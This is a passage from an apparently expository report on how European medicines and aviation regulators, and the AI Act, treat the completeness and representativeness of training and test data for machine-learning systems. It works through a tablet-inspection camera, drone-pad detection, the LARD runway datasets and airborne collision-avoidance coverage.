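The supplier in the example trained the model, but the manufacturer must still have the documentation and review it (2.2). The manufacturer therefore remains accountable and has a reason to secure access to the supplier's records in the contract.

Those records might show that most of the training images came from site A. But the draft has no section on whether training data are representative, and its detailed data rules concern the test. The Commission's summary of the consultation lists the quality of training data among the annex's points of emphasis, which makes the draft sound more complete than it is. Concentrating on the test makes some sense, since a good test will expose the camera's weakness at site B whatever caused it, but the manufacturer then learns of the problem late.

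After approval, the manufacturer must regularly check whether the inputs still fall within the input sample space, and define measures of drift, meaning gradual change in the input data (10.4). For the camera, one measure could be the average brightness of the images. If the lamps at site B dim with age, this measure falls and the manufacturer can act before anyone finds a missed crack. Brightness would not reveal a new coating that makes cracks finer, so choosing the measures again depends on knowing the process. The manufacturer must also monitor the model's performance (10.3), which takes more work because someone has to inspect a sample of accepted tablets for cracks the camera missed. Replacing the lamps is a change to the system, so the manufacturer must assess whether to repeat the test (10.1).

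### Comments on the draft and its status at the end of 2026

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), an industry body, asked for a definition of "subject matter expert" that makes clear who would qualify (ISPE, 2025). This is a fair request, because much depends on that person. It suggested deleting the sentence that makes the expert responsible for the acceptance criteria, arguing that the annex should set out what companies must achieve and let them decide how. The case for keeping the sentence is that otherwise the people who built the model could also decide how good it has to be. ISPE was also concerned that requiring "in-depth knowledge of the process" for the description of intended use might rule out new processes.

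In one comment on independence, ISPE suggests cutting clause 6.1 back to the bare principle because the details may be very difficult to apply in practice. In another, however, it suggests making the staff rule stricter by removing the exception for working in pairs, and keeping the people who collect test data separate from those who collect training data. The draft has no rule specifically for data collectors.

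EMA received about 1,300 comments in all, according to Bhandari. In a May 2026 interview in Cell & Gene, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, the interviewer said that most of the comments ask for a section on training data and bias. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, replied that companies want guidance on how to show that training data are representative. He did not promise such a section, and said the drafting group was still considering its approach.

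EMA held a workshop on the annex on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and the drafting group met in private on the second to review the experts' contributions. The questions on EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page for the event mostly concern whether to allow generative models and models that keep learning, and what safeguards they would need. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) set aside 55 minutes for human oversight and accountability, but none of the published questions asked who should judge whether test data are representative. Allowing models that keep learning would still affect the expert's task, because the draft relies on a description and criteria that somebody approves once, before a fixed model is tested.

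On 4 November 2026, Bhandari was still working from the 2025 consultation text and warned that the wording might change. EMA's *3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) had set a target of sending a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. By June 2026, publication was expected in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI guidance.

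## Aviation approval in Europe: the applicant answers for the data

The draft medicines annex names an expert but does not assign the choice of test data to anyone. European aviation guidance instead makes the applicant answerable for the data at every step, without specifying which expert should judge them. The applicant is the company seeking approval for a product or service, such as an aircraft manufacturer or an air traffic control provider.

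EASA's 2024 concept paper sets out the duty in detail for systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that team with a person (Level 2). EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Applicants still have reason to follow them, because EASA can apply them to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency and the applicant settle an open question about a design. A chapter on proportionality lets applicants adapt the objectives to the system, so a minor function should need less evidence than one whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

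### From the planned operation to the dataset

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting obstacles on a drone's delivery pad among the uses of AI in aviation. In the following example, whose details and figures are invented, a manufacturer develops this function for a service that flies medicines to hospitals in northern Finland. The table shows how one requirement, that the camera must detect a person on a snow-covered pad, passes through the steps that EASA expects. The codes are objective numbers from the concept paper.

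| Step | What the applicant does in the example |
|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Describes a delivery service that runs all year from 7 am to 10 pm. The drone stops its descent if the camera detects a person on the pad. |
| ODD | Lists three pad surfaces (dry, wet, snow-covered), three kinds of light (daylight, twilight, floodlit darkness) and heights from 5 to 30 metres. |
| Data requirements (DA-04) | Calls for at least 598 independent test images of people in each of the nine combinations of surface and light, spread over the range of heights, with a known date, pad and camera. |
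| Requirements for the labelling supplier (DM-02) | Tells the labelling firm to mark every person, including anyone partly behind a snowbank, and to have a second annotator check each snow image. |
| Verification of the data (DM-07) | Checks each delivery against the requirements, including the labels and the records of origin. |
| Coverage by the test data (DM-08) | Shows that the test set reaches the whole ODD, including snow in floodlit darkness. |

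Snow appears in the top row because the service runs in winter, and in the next row as a category of an operating parameter. EASA distinguishes the operating conditions of the whole system from the ODD of its learned component. Strong wind limits when the drone can fly but may hardly affect a photograph of the pad, so it could matter much less to the dataset than to the drone, whereas snow matters to both.

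The figure of 598 comes from the applicant's own safety analysis, in which the camera may miss at most one person in 200. By the same calculation as for the cracked tablets, a tester needs 598 images without a miss to show this with 95 per cent confidence, so nine cells need 5,382 images. If the limit were one miss in 100, each cell would need 299 images, and at one in 1,000 each would need 2,995. The size of the test set therefore depends on a judgement about harm that the applicant made before anyone took a photograph. There is no equally simple formula for the number of training images, because that depends on how easily the model learns to recognise a person on snow.

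Counting images is not enough to verify the data, because 700 images of people on snow in daylight could all come from two pads over one weekend. The data requirements therefore include dates and places. The labels need a separate check. If the labelling firm has repeatedly missed a nurse in white clothing against the snow, the model may learn to ignore people who look like that, and a test with the same faulty labels would score those misses as correct.

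In each of these cases the applicant is accountable, even where an outside firm made the mistake, because the applicant wrote the requirements, chose the supplier and accepted the delivery. This is sensible because only the applicant sees the whole process. The recording firm, for example, may never learn how many people the safety analysis allows the system to miss.

The chain also helps when the operation changes. If the operator adds pads under trees, the applicant can follow the new condition from the concept of operations to the ODD and find that the data requirements do not cover autumn leaves. This works only if the trees are added to the concept of operations, so someone who knows the pads has to review that document as well as the finished dataset.

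### Expert judgement without a named expert

The drone example shows why EASA expects assessing completeness to take so much expert work and judgement. A person who runs the hospital's pads might know that staff spread salt before each delivery, which melts the snow in the middle and leaves a dark, wet patch with a white rim. A recording firm that photographed evenly white pads would have followed the instruction to collect images of snow but missed the most common winter condition. The person who runs the pads could also say whether visitors ever wander onto them, which affects what kinds of people the images should show.

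EASA does not name an expert role for this judgement, and there are good reasons not to. Aviation covers tasks as different as suggesting radio frequencies and finding corrosion, and no one profession knows them all. An applicant with experience of an operation is probably better at choosing the right specialist than a regulator who writes one rule for every case. Naming a profession could also encourage applicants to get a signature from someone who had the right title but knew little about the pads.

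Because the duty falls on "the applicant", a manufacturer could leave the whole judgement to the data scientists who trained the model, and EASA might not find out. The draft medicines annex would at least let an inspector ask for the process expert. EASA could get much of the same benefit without prescribing a profession by asking each applicant to record who judged the data complete, what that person knows about the operation and what comparisons they made. EASA (2026) already suggests something similar for other authorities, in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It proposes asking applicants how they selected and labelled their datasets and whether the data are representative. It also proposes that authorities consider what expertise they need themselves and what they should leave to an independent assessor.

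The concept paper contains a safeguard against a different problem. Applicants can use many techniques to check completeness and representativeness, including statistical goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the proportions in a dataset with a target distribution. EASA wants applicants to set the requirements for choosing a technique before they choose one, to avoid justification after the fact. Otherwise a developer could try several techniques and report the one that the dataset passed. Suppose an inadequate dataset has a one-in-ten chance of passing any given check. If the developer tries five independent checks, the chance that it passes at least one is

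$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

Checks of the same dataset usually overlap, so the true figure would be lower than 41 per cent, though normally still higher than 10. For the drone, the applicant could require in advance that any technique examine combinations of surface and light and flag each combination with fewer than 598 images. This would rule out a technique that looks at one parameter at a time, however good its result.

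EASA does not set a numerical threshold for completeness either, but that choice is easier to defend. If the drone's test set contains no images of snow in floodlit darkness, it fills eight of nine cells, or 89 per cent. If the applicant merges twilight and darkness into one category called "low light", there are only six cells and the test set fills them all, so coverage rises to 100 per cent without any new photographs. A universal threshold of, say, 95 per cent would reward applicants for using broader categories, and a figure that suits a delivery pad would have no particular meaning for a system that predicts how fast an aircraft climbs.

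Without a threshold, however, applicants have to work out for themselves how to show that their data are sufficient. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) calls the ODD central to the developer's argument and notes that no regulatory guidance exists on tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. EASA expected to add this guidance later, drawing on certification projects, industry standards and research such as its project on machine learning application approval (MLEAP).

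### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a general rule on data for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes safety components of many regulated products. The amended text, which the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes as *Article 10*, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. For the drone, that setting is a hospital pad in northern Finland, so the use of images from southern Spain would need to be justified.

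Article 10 also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data represent, assess whether they have enough suitable data, and identify gaps that prevent compliance and ways to deal with them. It sets no numerical threshold and names no expert. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, the labels count as part of the data. The recital also allows a provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a system or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) to use outside firms that offer certified checks of its data, but a certificate alone would not be enough, because the data must still meet the Act's requirements.

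EASA's guidance seems stricter than Article 10 in two respects. First, the Act asks for data that are complete "to the best extent possible". If the drone maker tried hard to photograph snow at night and failed, it might argue that it had done its best. Under EASA's definition, the dataset would still not cover the ODD, and the maker would have to find more images or exclude snow at night from the approved conditions. Second, the Act allows datasets to meet its criteria in combination. On a literal reading, training data with snow could make up for test data without it. EASA wants the test data to cover the whole ODD on their own, which is the better rule for safety because a test without snow gives no estimate of how the camera performs in it.

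Aviation companies do not have to follow Article 10 directly. The AI Act lists aviation in Section B of its first annex, which covers sectors with their own approval systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Only a few articles of the amended Act apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 10 is not one of them.

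The connection is Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, "into account" when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. The requirements bind the drone manufacturer only once an aviation rule contains them. Article 108 originally changed six articles of the aviation regulation, on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Digital Omnibus changed seven more, in areas such as flight operations and aerodromes.

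The phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, it should consider the technical features of aviation and leave the existing authorities and approval procedures in place. The same law is stricter on machinery, where the Commission must adopt rules that ensure the high-risk requirements "are reflected", and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The aviation amendments contain no such deadline.

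Article 10 of the AI Act will not apply directly to a drone manufacturer, even after the Act's postponed dates. The Digital Omnibus moved the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, and the date that matters to the manufacturer is when the Commission and EASA turn the requirements into aviation rules.

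### Third-party suppliers under the Act

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies models, tools, services, components or processes for it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the AI Act. Article 25 does not mention datasets by name, but labelling is plausibly a service. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 88* supports a broad reading, since it includes suppliers involved in training and testing models. The Digital Omnibus added the written agreement to the list of obligations whose breach can lead to a fine.

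Such an agreement could solve some of the problems that car makers described. It could require a recording firm to hand over its list of failed recordings, for example, and a labelling firm to hand over its instructions to annotators. But the rule exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, so a manufacturer that builds on such material may have nobody to ask how it was made. The recital also protects suppliers' trade secrets, which a firm might invoke when a customer asks how it selected its images.

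The gap is larger for aviation. Article 108 refers only to the section of the Act that contains Article 10, and Article 25 is in a different section. The amended scope rule for Section B products does not include Article 25 either. The drone manufacturer therefore cannot rely on Article 25 to obtain records from its labelling firm. It needs a contract that entitles it to those records, and objective DM-02 is a reason to write one. If the contract is weak, the applicant is still accountable for the data but lacks the means to check them.

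### The 2025 proposal and what has followed

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications in response to the high-risk requirements of the AI Act. The full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), also mentions acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance is a method that an authority recognises as meeting a rule, though an applicant may propose another. The proposal differs from the concept paper mainly in legal status. The concept paper prepares applicants for what EASA may ask, while the proposal is draft regulatory material that they could eventually have to satisfy.

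The proposal has much the same scope. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, with other techniques to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *Navigating the Runway*, from Halldale, a publisher for the aviation training industry, reports that EASA would at first also limit how critical the functions can be and exclude systems that continue to learn during safety-related use. This exclusion matters for judging data because a camera that kept learning from every delivery would soon have learned from images that no expert had reviewed.

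The proposal is also only the first of two. It sets out a generic framework, which the second proposal is to bring into the regulations for individual areas of aviation. Until then, the first has no direct effect on any particular approval, even if EASA adopts it unchanged.

The consultation was due to close in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026). When EASA described its recent work to the September conference, it listed the proposal but reported no outcome of the consultation and did not mention a second proposal, so it may well have been behind its original schedule by then. EASA still described an approach in which the authority asks for evidence and the applicant supplies it, so there is no sign that it intends to move accountability to data suppliers.

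EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3, in which a person may supervise from a distance or not be present at all, and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). Such a model often practises in a simulator and may have no fixed dataset for an expert to inspect. For a drone that learned to land this way, the applicant would have to show that the simulator produces snow, darkness and people in suitable forms and proportions. Someone who knows the pads could still judge that, but would need to examine the simulator's settings as well as its pictures.

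Applicants are also waiting for an industry standard with guidance on developing aviation systems that use machine learning. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, its American partner, has worked on the subject since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the committee's target for publication.

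It missed that date. In its June 2026 annual report, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the working group responsible, showed it as a draft in October, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish supporting information and a separate report on use cases by the end of June 2027. One of its chairs is Fateh Kaakai of Thales, whose paper with colleagues supplied the take-off example and its overlooked air temperature. The other chair works for Airbus. Companies that will apply for approvals are thus helping to write the standard they may use to show that their data are sufficient. They know the practical difficulties well, but they also have an interest in requirements they can easily meet, so EASA's decision on whether to accept the standard will matter.

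## Runway detection: writing the data specification before collecting images

EASA expects applicants to write data requirements before they accept any data. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried this order on a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The team, from Airbus, the French railway company SNCF, the French defence procurement agency and two research institutes, followed the unfinished industry standard ED-324.

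In their system, a learned detector draws a box around the runway, another component finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and a geometric calculation then gives the aircraft's position. The dataset is for the detector.

### Describing an approach

On a normal landing, an aircraft descends at about 3 degrees towards an aiming point 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. Cappi and colleagues describe the permitted approaches with six operating parameters, three for the aircraft's position and three for its attitude (which way it points and leans). The position ranges form a cone. At the far end, the aircraft may be up to 390 metres to either side of the centreline and between about 210 and 370 metres above the runway. At the near end, it may be at most 10 metres to either side.

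Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues had already used these ranges to build the public Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset (*LARD*, 2023). Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues revised the ranges in *LARD 2.0* (2026).

| Parameter | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 150 to 5,560 m from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m from the start of the runway |
| Glide angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
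| Lateral angle | up to 4° either side | up to 3° either side |
| Yaw (heading relative to the runway) | up to 10° either way | up to 24° beyond 2,500 m, 18.5° closer in |
| Pitch (nose down or up) | 8° down to level | 15° down to 5° up |
| Roll | up to 10° either way | up to 30° beyond 4,500 m, 15° down to 2,500 m, 10° closer in |

The original ranges came from aeronautical standards, but Bougacha and colleagues found that LARD's position sampling produced unrealistic landings. In their version, the limits on roll and yaw depend on distance. An aircraft 5 kilometres out may still bank steeply to line up with the runway, but the same bank would be alarming just before touchdown.

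A pilot might also have questioned the original limit on yaw. In a crosswind, pilots point the nose into the wind to stay on the centreline. At 140 knots in a 30-knot crosswind, the angle is $\arcsin(30/140)$, or about 12 degrees, so a demanding but possible approach would have fallen outside the specification. Cappi and colleagues want experts who know the planned operation in depth to define its limits before data scientists start work. They also suggest adding scenarios such as crosswind landings, or approaches taken from recorded air traffic.

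The specification restricts runway type, weather and light. The runway must have a "piano", the pattern of stripes near its start, and must be fully visible. The aircraft must also be inside the cone of only one runway. The engineers added this condition because a detector alone can hardly determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, and they noted that it would have to be negotiated with those responsible for the whole system. The condition simplified the task but limited the first version of LARD to single-runway airports. Airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues.

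Cappi and colleagues restricted the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite photographs, could not produce bad weather or realistic nights. They did not consider this limitation critical. A system that works only in good weather could still be useful. Ducoffe and colleagues explain that airliners can already land automatically, but that the cost and the effect on airport traffic confine this to bad weather, and in good visibility a pilot must still see the runway. However, the available images determined the operating conditions, and the method calls for the reverse. Someone who knows the operation should decide whether such a restriction is acceptable.

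### From the approach cone to the image

To find out what these approaches look like through the camera, engineers calculate where the runway's corners appear in the image. One matrix converts the corners' positions on Earth into positions relative to the camera, and another converts those into pixels. For the runway's apparent width $w$, the calculation is roughly

$$w = \frac{f\,W}{d},$$

where $W$ is the real width, $d$ the distance and $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels. Images in LARD 2.0 are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, so $f$ is about 887. A runway 45 metres wide then appears about 7 pixels wide from 6,000 metres away and 143 pixels wide from 280 metres.

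This shows a gap that would not appear in a table of distances. If a developer spaces images evenly between 280 and 6,000 metres, only about 5 per cent show the runway at more than half its greatest apparent width. Cappi and colleagues found that LARD has few large bounding boxes and warned that this might bias learning for the last part of the approach.

Geometry does not describe the rest of the picture, so they also propose working with domain experts to list the visual elements people use to recognise a runway. Some are essential, such as the four-sided outline and the main markings. Others help but may be absent, such as a control tower or black tyre marks. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference, and cars or a central barrier indicate that the supposed runway is a motorway. A pilot would know that the useful elements change with distance, since painted stripes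 may be invisible from several kilometres away.

Developers can use such a list to correct their data. If an analysis shows that a detector relies on green surroundings, for example, they can add images of runways in snow or desert. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) describes deriving an "exhaustive" list of attributes from the ODD. Cappi and colleagues concede, however, that a full description of the operating conditions could be infinite, so experts have to choose what to leave out.

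### What checks of LARD found

The original training set contains 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports, about 450 per runway. The test set has 2,315 images, of which 103 are hand-labelled real frames from landing videos. The rest are synthetic images of runways that do not appear in the training set. A detector that failed on every real image could still be right on more than 95 per cent of the test set.

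Cappi and colleagues checked completeness by plotting the aircraft positions, which spanned the whole cone, and by mapping the airports. For representativeness, they assumed that the test set represented the operating conditions and compared the training set with it. This is weak evidence, because the same software generated almost all of both sets. The few real frames were more informative. The runway tends to appear towards the bottom right of these frames, apparently because of where the cameras were placed in the cockpits. A camera inside a cockpit may also miss a runway corner, which never happens in the synthetic images.

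*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* later reported that only 7,868 of 12,212 training images (64 per cent) lie inside the approach cone. The earlier plots had shown images in every part of the cone, but they left out the aircraft's attitude and did not count the images outside. Many images may fall outside the cone because Ducoffe and colleagues varied the parameters with Gaussian noise, which has no hard limits. If each of six parameters independently stayed in range in 93 per cent of images, all six would be in range in only about 65 per cent ($0.93^6$). The count covers only geometry, because LARD's records contain no information on weather or lighting.

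The researchers removed the images outside the cone and trained a small detector on 6,410 of the remaining images, which showed 22 runways. It made an error on 20 per cent of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The test was strict: a predicted box counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70 per cent of their combined area. The published figures imply an error rate of about 20 per cent inside the cone and 22 per cent outside it, so being outside the cone explains little of the overall error rate.

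The choice of airports may explain more. Lindén, Forsberg and colleagues (2021), in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, found that airport location was the most critical parameter to vary. Twenty-two runways are not many, and the six ranges don't specify how many airports the data must include.

Image quality also affected the error rate. When the researchers added artificial fog to the test images, the rate reached 29 per cent at the highest setting. Heavy digital noise raised it to 82 per cent. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so these images would still have passed a check against the cone.

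Results for finding the corners look better. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), the best versions of three networks trained on LARD had typical errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. But the researchers had already cropped each image around the runway, so these figures apply only when the detector has found the runway correctly.

### The Dataset Definition Standard

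*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) had earlier set out general rules for building datasets. The rules are recommendations rather than a standard, written by engineers from the rail, aviation and car industries, who call the document a work in progress.

Under the standard, developers specify a dataset rigorously before acquiring it and check afterwards that it complies, to prevent accidental patterns. In the standard's example, every cat in a collection of pet photographs is indoors beside a food bowl and every dog is outdoors against a green background, so a model could learn to recognise the background. The number of LARD images outside the cone shows that the check is necessary even when a program generates the data from a specification.

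Developers must also define the ODD's variables and be able to trace the datasets to them. They can largely do this for geometry with LARD's synthetic images, because each has a record of the airport, runway, position and attitude. They can't trace these images to weather in the same way, and the real video frames have no record of the aircraft's position.

The standard requires enough examples of each situation, meaning an object of interest combined with a range of conditions. It gives no number and states that the right one is hard to determine. It requires operational proportions only for evaluating performance, not for training, which supports the more flexible reading of EASA's guidance. LARD 2.0 does not supply operational proportions, because its plan was to use ten random positions in each of three distance segments for every runway, busy or quiet.

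Under the standard, domain experts check the accuracy of labels on a representative subset and resolve ambiguous cases. The standard doesn't specify who should judge whether the right situations were chosen.

The rule that is hardest for LARD to meet concerns the acquisition chain, meaning the camera, its settings and everything that happens to an image before the model receives it. The chain used to collect the data should be as close as possible to the one used in operation. Developers must identify any differences and estimate their effect, and they should validate the finished system on data from the operational chain. Satellite renderings can therefore be acceptable for training if someone has measured the effect of the differences, but they cannot replace real images in the final validation.

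### Whether a synthetic image counts as coverage

Cappi and colleagues wrote that accepting synthetic images would need a rationale and a verification activity, and left both to future work. The practical case for synthetic images is strong because flights with cameras are expensive and collecting data in bad conditions can be dangerous. A simulator can produce images of a night landing at any airport, with exact labels. But a synthetic image can have all the right operating parameters and still differ from a photograph in ways that affect a detector's performance.

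Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, using private images from Airbus. They had 1,000 real daytime training images from 19 airports and used the flight simulator X-Plane 12 to generate 10,000 synthetic images, half of them at night, from 199 airports. They tested detectors on 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight other airports and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more runways, reports fewer false ones and draws tighter boxes.

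| Training data | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, randomly mixed | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Synthetic images clearly helped at night. The real and synthetic training sets gave almost equal scores by day, which suggests that much of the gain at night came from the night images. Some of it may also come from the larger number of images and airports, and Chigot and colleagues give no night score for a detector trained only on synthetic daytime images.

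The mixed detector still scored 23 points lower at night than by day. Runways may simply be harder to detect at night, and there was no detector trained on real night images for comparison. By almost any count, 5,000 synthetic images would fill the "night" cell, but it took the 200 real night images to measure how well the detector works there.

LARD 2.0 shows that the choice of simulator matters too. Bougacha and colleagues generated images from the same list of approaches with five programs (Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator), so the images fall into essentially the same cells of the ODD. Yet a detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other four programs, while training on all five sources gave the best average result. The test images were all synthetic, so this comparison may be a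 poor guide to performance on real ones. Chigot and colleagues found that training on X-Plane images worked about as well as training on real images when they tested on real daytime photographs, though they used a different detector and different data.

Synthetic data can also have their own gaps. The LARD 2.0 team started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 because of poor satellite images. For the remaining 980 or so runways, its plan implied about 147,000 images, and about 110,000 passed quality control. The team rejected images with missing runway markings, implausible ground heights or a camera position inside a hillside, so airports in mountains may well have lost more images, much as the invented recording firm lost its recordings of the heaviest rain.

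It seems reasonable to count synthetic images towards completeness in training if the developer reports them separately. In testing, they should count only for conditions where the detector has made similar errors on synthetic images and some real ones. Engineers can measure that similarity, but someone with operational knowledge has to choose which conditions to check, since nobody will collect real images for all of them.

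### Letting software select the data

LARD contains images generated to fit a specification. A developer who already has a large dataset could instead use software to select the data points that satisfy the ODD. Martin Rabe of the Technical University of Ilmenau proposes this for cars and drones in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a doctoral plan published in June 2026.

Rabe's method starts with a description in ordinary language that domain experts and others can read. Developers identify its dimensions, such as road type and weather, and turn it into a formal set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the possible movements of the vehicle and of other road users or aircraft with the surroundings. Logical rules remove impossible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway at right angles. Software then matches data points to scenarios and checks whether the scenarios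 are covered, each has a minimum number of data points, and the distribution is unbiased. Developers remove unneeded data and collect more where there are gaps.

Rabe has not yet shown that this works. The abstract mentions a substantial reduction in data while preserving performance, but the proposal reports no measurements and lists tests on three public driving datasets as future work. The method also depends on knowing the conditions in each image. One of Rabe's examples is a minimum illumination of 500 lux, but an ordinary photograph doesn't record the light level in lux. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* describes a partial remedy, in which AI models that process both text and images check whether the attributes of an ODD are present in a dataset. Any mistakes by those models would put images in the wrong cells.

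Removing the 4,344 LARD images outside the approach cone was a simple form of automatic selection. The researchers did not train a second detector on all 12,212 images, so the experiment does not show whether the removal helped.

Bougacha and colleagues offer indirect evidence that strict selection can make a detector miss runways when the aircraft is just outside the ODD. They trained one detector to report runways only when the aircraft was inside the ODD, and another to report them also when it was slightly outside. Of 8,178 runways in the slightly-outside group, the first detector found 4,632 and the second 7,808. On a score that did not penalise these extra detections, the two were almost equal overall. The experiment changed which runways the detectors should report but did not delete any images. Still, it suggests that a filter should keep a margin around the ODD. A pilot would have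 a better idea than a programmer of how far an aircraft is likely to stray.

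## Airborne collision avoidance: measuring gaps and proportions

A photograph of a runway contains far more than six geometric parameters can describe. An airborne collision avoidance system can take simpler input, a handful of numbers such as the altitude of another aircraft and the time until the two aircraft pass each other. Engineers can divide the possible values of all these numbers into cells and count the data in each cell. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center did this in two studies published in 2026, one on completeness and the other on representativeness.

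Both studies used 1.97 million rows of data, each recording the state of a simulated encounter between two aircraft at one moment. The encounters began about 55 seconds before closest approach, and about 30 seconds before it the simulated aircraft automatically followed the advice of an experimental neural network. One network advises on climbing and descending, and another on turning. The team had produced the data for earlier work and had not designed the encounters to cover the ODD.

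### Reducing 55 million cells to 76,416

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) divided the five inputs of the vertical system into bins for the completeness study in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*.

| Operating parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | 1,500 ft below to 1,500 ft above | 100 | 100 |
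| Own vertical speed | 3,200 ft/min down to 3,200 ft/min up | 32 | 32 |
| Vertical speed of the other aircraft | 3,200 ft/min down to 3,200 ft/min up | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

The first set of bins gives 55,296,000 cells. The researchers then reduced the other aircraft's vertical speed to a single bin because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. They did the same for the network's previous advice, which the network uses to avoid switching back and forth, because it does not describe where the aircraft are. This left 192,000 cells, a reduction of 99.7 per cent.

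These two simplifications removed far more cells than the flight physics that followed, and they also left more conditions uncovered. The network's advice in a given position may depend on its previous advice, so a single data point in a cell covers only one of nine possibilities. A network could also be approved on this evidence without any data on encounters with another aircraft that was climbing or descending.

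Two rules based on flight mechanics then reduced the number of cells by another 60 per cent. The first concerns altitude. The researchers count a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as a conflict, and the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With $\tau$ seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the present difference in altitude is at most

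$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\ 100 + 53.3\,\tau) \text{ feet}.$$

Ten seconds before closest approach, the limit is 633 feet. An aircraft 1,000 feet higher cannot become a threat in that time, so the first rule removes that cell. At about 26 seconds or more, the limit covers the whole altitude range. The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the other aircraft is above and one's own is descending.

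The altitude rule removes 39,168 cells and the second rule removes half of the rest, leaving 76,416. All the removed situations are physically possible, since aircraft often pass each other with 1,000 feet between them and often move apart. The rules removed 4,454 of the 6,455 cells that the simulated data reached. The researchers judged the excluded situations harmless, which is a judgement about hazards as well as physics.

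Stefani and colleagues consider the reduction conservative, in that it discards no combination relevant to safety. This is reasonable for predicting a collision if the other aircraft stays level. If the other aircraft may also descend, it can catch up with a descending aircraft below it, and the second rule no longer holds. The network itself can also create a conflict if two aircraft are safely moving apart and it wrongly advises the lower one to climb. A pilot or an air traffic controller might therefore want some of the "harmless" cells back in the test.

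### Coverage and the list of gaps

EASA's concept paper suggests counting the data points in each cell, which EASA calls a hyper-cube, as one way to analyse completeness. Stefani and colleagues require one data point in every remaining cell. If $N$ is the number of required cells and $N_c$ the number that contain data, the criterion is

$$r = \frac{N_c}{N} = 1.$$

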